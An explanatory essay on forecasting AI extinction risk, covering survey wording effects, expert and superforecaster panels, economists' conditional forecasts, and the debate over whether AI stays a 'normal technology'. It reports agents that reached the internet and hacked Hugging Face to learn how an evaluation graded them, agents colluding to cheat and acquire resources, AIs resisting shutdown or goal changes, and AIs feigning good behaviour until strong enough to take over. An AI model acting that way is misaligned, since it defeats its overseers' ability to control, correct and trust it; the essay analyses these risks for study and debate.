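The first estimate of extinction from any cause is 750,000 times the second. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% risk of extinction from AI means an expected 160 million deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. This difference is far larger than any other wording effect described so far.

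The follow-up changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so researchers can't tell from the medians how much each contributed. They would need two more groups, one giving percentages after seeing the examples and one filling in "1 in X" without them.

Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team later repeated the survey without the rarest events on the list, several people picked the lowest probability that remained. They were apparently using the list as a scale, and may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on it.

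The format could easily matter too. To give "1 in 15 million" as a percentage, someone has to write 0.0000067%, which few people would think to do. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies can be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, because they avoid decimals. But it warns that "1 in X" confuses readers, who sometimes think a 1-in-700 risk is greater than a 1-in-500 risk because 700 is the bigger number. This advice is about reading probabilities, and people may make different mistakes when writing them.

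Neither of the two answers may be what people really believed. The 5% is doubtful because many people use small percentages loosely. Karger thinks they often don't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. He recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing extinction. Asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she said no, it was maybe 15%.

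The answer of 1 in 15 million conflicts with the 0.004% (1 in 25,000) chance of extinction from natural causes that superforecasters and experts agreed on. Extinction from all causes together can't be less likely than extinction from natural causes alone, but this answer makes it 600 times less likely. Most of the people surveyed had probably never tried to put a number on human extinction, so they may not have had a settled belief for either question to reveal.

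Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question, but it shows why researchers hope that well-chosen comparisons could make people more accurate.

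### What an expert means by 5%

Critics have also wondered whether the AI researchers in Grace's survey, whose median estimate for extinction was 5%, meant a far smaller number. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt they should enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many other respondents wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if only those who wrote 5% meant a number near zero.

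She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the huge drop only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. In her survey, the people who had thought most about advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. Their estimates should have been lower if thinking about rare events made people abandon high ones.

Her point about whole numbers is a good reply to the idea that people round up from a tiny probability. It is less convincing about people who use "5%" to mean "unlikely", as Khan seems to have used 15%. Her point about people who have thought more is also weak, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

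The survey's mean is harder to explain away than its median. On the most general of the three extinction questions, 47% of the researchers answered 10% or more. If everyone else had meant zero, the median would drop to zero, but the mean would still be at least 4.7%. The mean would be close to the public's 1 in 30 million only if nearly all the researchers who wrote 10%, 20% or 50% had also meant something tiny.

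A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. When Karger was interviewed in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" question on either group.

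### Measuring very small probabilities

People often ignore very unlikely events, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring a belief seems to change it.

The usual way to check a forecaster also fails for tiny probabilities. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated events a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that result was about 90% if the forecaster was right, and 99.99% if the true probability of each event was one in a million. So we can barely tell from the 100 events which number was better, although one is 1,000 times the other.

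Researchers can get around this by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as unusual causes of death, and seeing which way of asking gives the most accurate answers. Morris mentions two other plans. One is to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. The other is to ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader of the post, Stan Pinsent, suggested having people choose a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it.

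By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on this for the institute. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers, though Karger wasn't sure the results would hold up. A method that works for lightning and bee stings might still fail for AI, because nobody has a record of past extinctions to compare the answers with. Karger proposes working up through intermediate cases, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now. About a year later, the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

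### The questions that now have answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group gave to the AI progress that happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
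| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Forecasting closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

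Each of these four results was two to four times as likely according to the experts as according to the superforecasters. But all four largely reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single result, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1.

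The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

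*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. A rule that assumes nothing will change would also correctly predict human survival every year until an extinction, which it would miss.

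The AI results are a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow AI progress. Participants less worried about AI tended to expect progress to slow, so some of them should now raise their estimates. But a model can win a gold medal in mathematics without being any likelier to seize power. The tournament's resolved questions about AI measured its abilities and related trends, and extinction also depends on what goals AIs have and how people respond to them.

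The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how much long-range risk they expected. This result doesn't vindicate either the sceptics or the worried, because the two sides had made similar short-range forecasts and their accuracy scores could not differ much.

Experts and superforecasters who are equally accurate over two or three years may still differ in how well they predict 2100. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though they didn't have the same advantage on every subject. Expertise may help with some distant questions, but those specialists could study countries that had already acquired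 nuclear weapons, while people forecasting extinction from AI have no past cases to study.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

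## A panel of experts given three speeds of AI progress

Nobody will know for decades which of the tournament's forecasters were right about extinction. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys that also ask experts about nearer dates. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started with 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

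One early question gave the panel three scenarios for the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes each in several paragraphs, and the table gives some of the details.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to things like solar cells, but no revolutions | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
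| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels | Prize-winning novels |
| Robots at home | Load a dishwasher slowly, in some homes | As fast as most people, in any American home | Faster than most people, anywhere, and able to fix the plumbing |

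The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it for that. They cover the speed of progress, not whether the results are good or bad. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### What the three options left out

In November 2025, soon after the institute published these figures, the online commentator Yarrow Bouchard raised three objections to them.

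Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had no matching scenario to choose. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under 0.1%, and pointed out that one online forecasting community didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Calling the scenario "slow" may also suggest that it is the least people should expect.

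Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that some panellists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. The question asked which scenario would "best match" the world of 2030, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow".

Bouchard next objected that the institute's announcement left out that qualification. It reported a 23% chance of a rapid scenario and then listed achievements such as prize-worthy novels and new cancer cures. But a scenario can be the closest of the three without matching well. For example, "rapid" may well be the closest if AI in 2030 outperforms every scientist and programmer but can't write a decent novel or fix a sink. The chance that the whole description comes true must therefore be lower than the chance that it is the closest, and could be far lower.

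### How a 23% belief becomes a 36% answer

Bouchard also noticed that the experts had been asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The two can differ widely. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

titotal, the blogger who had criticised AI 2027's models, took up the point and worked through an example. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert gives a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, the expert still gives a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

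0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

So an expert who reasons perfectly would answer 36% while believing 23%. If the panel has a 10% chance of making a mistake in each direction, the answer is 28%.

The same calculation works for the share of panellists, which is what the institute asked for. An expert who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" in a rapid world, and 20% otherwise, expects an average share of 36%. That is the best answer if the institute scores answers by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that result is more likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

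We can also work backwards from an expert's answer. An expert who answered 23% and had the same opinion of the panel would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If the expert assumed the 10% error rate instead, the same answer would imply a belief of 16%. The institute didn't ask its experts how reliable they thought the panel was, so it can't correct their answers this way.

This matters particularly for finding out whether experts have polarised views. One expert might be sure that AI in 2030 will be on the border between moderate and rapid, and so expect half the panel to choose each. Another might give a 50% chance to an obvious explosion of progress and a 50% chance to almost none. Both should answer that 50% of the panel will choose "rapid", so their answers would not show that only the second expects an extreme outcome.

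Many respondents probably answered a simpler question than the one they were asked. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. Even the institute's researchers described it in two other ways, once in the report's text and once in a footnote. Gizmodo reported the figure as the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

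### The institute's defence

Murphy defended the short list of scenarios as a compromise. Covering every possibility would take many more scenarios, and tired respondents give worse answers. He said the panel answers many other questions, and this one wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities. That is a reasonable way to design a survey, but it means the 23% and the 28% aren't evidence about extremes.

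The odd wording also makes the forecasts easier to score. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can't directly score anyone's probability of "rapid progress", but it can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them. Karger added that asking people about their colleagues is useful even when the person answering is stubborn. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his guess about what everyone else will say may still be informative.

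titotal accepted that some questions need a score, but thought one number couldn't do both jobs. A forecaster may answer 50% because rapid progress is a toss-up, or because the panel is so unreliable that its verdict is. titotal suggested asking people for their own probability first, and then for a prediction of the panel's vote.

The institute agreed almost immediately to restore "best matching". By early December 2025 it had also changed the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That sentence is now accurate, but the correction doesn't fix answers from people who misunderstood the question. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which also rest on other evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the survey.

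### From windscreen wipers to the rise of humans

The same survey also asked about AI's impact using the "technological Richter scale", which the election forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. The scale has ten levels, and the panel gave the probability that each of the top six would best describe AI's impact by the end of 2040. These are the experts' own probabilities, but the institute will never score them because the levels are too subjective.

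The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for levels 8 to 10, and the first row of the table is the remainder.

| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 7: technology of the month, year or decade | A brand of windscreen wipers, the video recorder, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
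| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, up from 32% nine months earlier, and their total for levels 8 to 10 rose from 63% to 70%. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of these people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

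The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also grew, from 38% to 53%. That level is comparable to electricity and falls between the two ends of the scale.

The scale measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good, so utopia and extinction would presumably both belong at level 10. If so, the average expert gave them a combined probability of at most 11%. Any tendency to spread probability evenly over the six options would have raised that figure. But the forecast is only for 2040, and someone who expects AI to transform everything in the 2050s could sincerely choose level 8 for that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all.

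An unlikely outcome at the top of such a scale can also deserve a lot of attention. The scale is only roughly logarithmic, but if we guess that each level has ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for about 80% of the impact the average expert expects, despite its 11% probability.

### How fast, and with what effect

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how those capabilities will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two by asking for forecasts that assume a particular speed of AI progress.

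Two economists can agree overall while disagreeing about both parts. One gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects it to bring growth of 3% a year. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 7%. If both expect 2% growth otherwise, their overall forecasts are the same:

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.5%

The two economists would appear to agree in a survey that collected only their overall forecasts. But if AI progress turned out to be rapid, the first would raise their forecast by half a point and the second by four and a half points.

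Karger and colleagues collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026. Their main sample was 69 economists, and they also surveyed AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. The survey took people eight hours on average. It used the earlier panel's three scenarios with better wording, and respondents gave the probability that each would be a future panel's most common choice. That is a real probability, although titotal's sum still applies to it. Respondents also saw the earlier panel's average answers, which could have pulled their own answers toward those averages.

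The economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. These are their median forecasts for the American economy:

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

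Even if AI outperforms the best human workers by 2030, the median economist expects growth slightly below the American average for 1951 to 1973. In their written explanations, economists most often said that businesses take a long time to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. The AI professionals expect faster growth, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

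Karger and colleagues then calculated what accounts for the spread of forecasts. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about what happens at a given speed of AI progress accounts for 16%, and disagreement about the speed itself for only 0.3%. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects. This contradicts the economic researcher Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people disagree about AI's future abilities and largely agree about the economics.

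The 0.3% is small even though economists disagree about speed. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But if an economist thinks that even rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth, changing the probability of rapid progress hardly changes the forecast. The scenarios are also broad. One person may imagine "rapid" progress that barely fits the description while another imagines a superintelligence, and their different growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but judge from the written explanations that it was small.

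These forecasts reveal very little about extinction. Respondents were told to enter −100% for growth if human economic activity had ceased. But the survey asked only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so an economist who gave extinction a 5% chance could enter ordinary values for all three.

The panel addressed catastrophe directly in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

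| By | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the earlier tournament, so those groups may have been picturing different speeds. A world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as having weaker regulation, so speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference in risk. Even with rapid progress, the panel thought such a catastrophe was less likely than not.

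### What happened in 2026

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with what has happened. The clearest case concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with $1 million for the first correct solution to each (Fortune, 2026). Mathematicians had solved one of them by August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on a survey of 277 experts that August and September, which asked whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

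AI did it within about a year, when it resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow, and the proof-checking software Lean confirmed the result. Quanta Magazine called it by far the most important proof yet from an AI model.

The forecasting institute may take longer to score the question. Its rules require the Clay institute to report that someone has found a solution. If people did part of the work, five mathematicians must also vote on whether AI's contribution was essential. Other forecasters had also expected a longer wait. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked when an AI working alone would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

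An event with a 60% chance should usually happen, so the result alone doesn't count against the median expert's forecast, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same every year until 2040, a 60% forecast would imply about 6% a year, an 81% forecast 10%, and a 30% forecast about 2%. A solution in the first year therefore favours the confident quarter of experts over the doubtful quarter by four or five to one. Most people probably expected the chance to grow over time, which would make such an early solution even more surprising.

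Progress in software was also quick. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Another forecast shows how much the exact terms can matter. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

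These events are good evidence against at least the slow scenario's description of research, in which AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems at the end of 2030. Anyone who gave the scenario a high probability mainly because they doubted AI's originality now has good reason to lower it. Bouchard's objection that the slow scenario was too ambitious looks much weaker for mathematics than for household robots, which the Navier–Stokes result has no bearing on.

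It is harder to judge moderate forecasts in general from this. Software can check every step of a proof, but nothing similar exists for running a hospital or a government. Early results also do little to show whose long-range views are right. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Some people in the second group expect test scores to rise just as fast, but think the scores are a poor guide to when AI will match humans at everything.

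The economists' conditional forecasts let us estimate how much faster progress should change their overall view. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade someone to raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, with 40% for moderate and 10% for slow. The economists' median growth forecast for the moderate scenario is 2.6%, so their expected growth up to 2030 becomes

0.5 × 3.3% + 0.4 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 2.0% = 2.9%

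That is only 0.4 points above their original 2.5%. Their moderate forecast for the economy depends much more on the 3.3%, and solving a mathematical problem early doesn't show whether that number is right.

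## The dispute over whether middling outcomes are likely

Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects fairly ordinary growth. Writers disagree about whether a world with extremely capable AI could stay that ordinary. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such AI would lead to human extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people still in charge.

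In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel of Vox reports that Yudkowsky has put the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and that Soares puts it "above 95 percent". But their case includes a more general argument that middling outcomes are unstable, which people can accept without sharing their pessimism.

### Why the middle might not last

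The argument starts from the claim that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Soares and Yudkowsky helped write, uses the board game Go as an example. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best ones. A period when AI roughly matches human ability could be just as short.

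AIs that can finish long, difficult projects will probably behave as if they have goals, because they have to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way. Once such an AI is far better than people at science, business and war, the future depends mostly on its goals.

The result would then be hard to reverse. An AI can achieve almost any goal, good or bad, more reliably if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. An AI with that much power would leave the world in a middling state only if its goals happened to favour that, since it could easily do far more for people or take everything they depend on.

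None of this settles whether the outcome would be good or bad. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they think nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. Samuel explains that, in their view, companies grow AIs rather than build them, because they feed an AI huge amounts of text until it works and don't understand the numbers inside it. Some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, although nobody trained them to. Yet Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and he wants humanity to build a superintelligence eventually so that people can settle other solar systems.

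Suppose two people accept that middling outcomes are unstable, and both see an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century. The first thinks it would have a 97% chance of having the wrong goals, which gives a 78% chance of disaster and a 2% chance of utopia. The second thinks its goals are equally likely to be right or wrong, which gives a 40% chance of each. They agree that the middle is unstable, but only the second sees a substantial chance of both extremes.

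### Why the middle might last for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it. Before that, researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of all working hours.

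Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn from experience because companies couldn't let them crash thousands of times, whereas the AI AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

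Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power. An AI needs access to bank accounts, factories or weapons before it can do much harm, and people can limit that access, monitor how the AI uses it and install automatic shut-offs. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed a shop, its owners would redesign it long before anyone let it run something important. They expect supervising AIs to make up a growing share of human work.

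The future they expect is middling only compared with utopia and extinction. It includes changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, possibly with heavy job losses in some occupations, more inequality and weaker democracies.

They don't give probabilities, but say they are describing "the median outcome". Taken literally, this leaves plenty of room for extremes, since even someone who expects either utopia or disaster can have a middling median. They also leave out military AI, where fear of a rival might persuade a government to skip the slow testing their argument relies on.

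### What each side has to assume

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AIs the right goals, whether an AI takeover would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The last question is especially important for whether middling outcomes are likely. If people spend many years with slightly weaker AIs, they can learn from failures they survive and build better defences, but they may not have time if AI becomes superhuman as quickly as it did in Go.

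Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against the book's story. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The objection has some force, since a believer can explain an AI's good behaviour by saying it is waiting until it is strong enough to take over. But that explanation could be true, and an AI that was waiting would pass the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

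Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They point out that people can use AI to detect it, and can examine the inside of an AI, which they can't do with a human liar. This reply assumes that the AIs doing the checking are honest and nearly as capable as the ones they check.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both parts of the argument that a middling outcome would last. The project expects AIs to start repeatedly improving themselves within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would get past the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that an AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design, because the limits are external to the AI. For example, an AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait years for drug trial results.

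That answer works better for benefits than for harms, because an AI trying to seize power wouldn't need a regulator's approval. The two sides also disagree about how far AI can outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that evolution never selected people for their forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, which was about people with training and tools.

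Samuel compares reading the two sides to looking at the duck-rabbit drawing, because each view was convincing until the other replaced it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two may produce an inconsistent jumble, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. Readers can still give each view a probability. For example, a reader might give "normal technology" a 60% chance of being right and Yudkowsky and Soares's account a 40% chance, and put the risk of disaster at 1% under the first and 95% under the second. That reader should estimate the total risk at 38.6%, but would estimate only 1% if they treated the more likely view as certain.

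### Revisions in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but worried much more than they did about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor then clarified their position in May. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up. They recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting powerful models would help for only a few months, because rivals quickly catch up.

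The pace of economic change and the risk of catastrophe are separate questions. If businesses take 30 years to adopt AI, the economy may change slowly, but a terrorist or a misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe in the first year.

In a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AIs improving themselves. The original essay had said its argument for slow effects was valid however fast AI methods improved. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in a 2025 footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so the keynote mostly gave that exception more prominence. Narayanan still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

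The summer's incidents tested the idea that people can limit what AIs can access. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They offer their essay as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Two days later, in a post called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien cited agents that had worked together to cheat and to acquire resources.

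The agents got access that nobody meant to give them, so the controls at one leading company were weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. But people regained control, which would be impossible in the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The incidents are better evidence about how carefully companies run their agents today than about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

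The evidence on self-improvement also fits both views. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This could equally be the start of a runaway cycle or the gradual growth of automation in AI research that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before its shares were due to start trading.

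Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. A person can expect AI to automate AI research, surpass people and transform the world, but doubt that all this will happen within a few years. That person might think a middling outcome is likely in 2035 and an extreme one is likely by 2100. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not a normal technology.

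### Twelve ways it could turn out

Both sides say little about a world where superintelligence exists but the result is neither wonderful nor fatal. The physicist Max Tegmark listed 12 possible aftermaths in his book *Life 3.0*, while AI 2027 has only two endings. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises Tegmark's 12, and Innovation Vista sorts them into the three groups below.

| Group | Scenarios |
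| --- | --- |
| People and superintelligence coexist | **Libertarian utopia:** property rights keep the peace. **Benevolent dictator:** an AI enforces strict rules that most people like. **Protector god:** an AI helps so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. **Enslaved god:** people control the AI and use it for good or ill. **Zookeeper:** an AI keeps some unhappy humans around. |
| Something prevents superintelligence, or any further one | **Egalitarian utopia:** shared property leaves little reason to build one. **Gatekeeper:** an AI exists only to stop others being built. **1984:** a surveillance state bans the research. **Reversion:** people give up modern technology. |
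| Humanity dies out | **Conquerors:** AIs get rid of us. **Descendants:** AIs replace us gently, as children replace their parents. **Self-destruction:** we kill ourselves some other way first. |

Several of these scenarios are hard to place on a scale from very good to very bad. Most people would probably call the zookeeper's world bad but better than extinction, while the enslaved god could lead to almost any outcome, depending on who controls it.

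The gatekeeper is a counterexample to part of the instability argument. This superintelligence uses its power to prevent further change, so its world could be permanent without being wonderful or terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people would have to give the gatekeeper exactly the right goals, which they think nobody can do.

Someone who split their probability evenly over the 12 scenarios would give human extinction 25%, only because three of the descriptions end that way.

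### A slow path to a very bad end

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that a catastrophe could happen without an AI breaking out or attacking anyone. People could lose their influence over society through ordinary decisions to use AI where it is cheaper or better. Governments now have a reason to listen to people because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AIs as officials and soldiers would have less reason to listen. Companies could also come to depend less on human workers and customers. If these changes reinforced each other, people might become unable to protect even their basic interests.

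This account shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of gradual change but still ends in an existential catastrophe. They agree that AI could concentrate power and weaken democracy, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would notice these harms and reverse them in time.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their jobs and influence can still vote, strike or ban things for a while. But governments have a reason to hesitate, because a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

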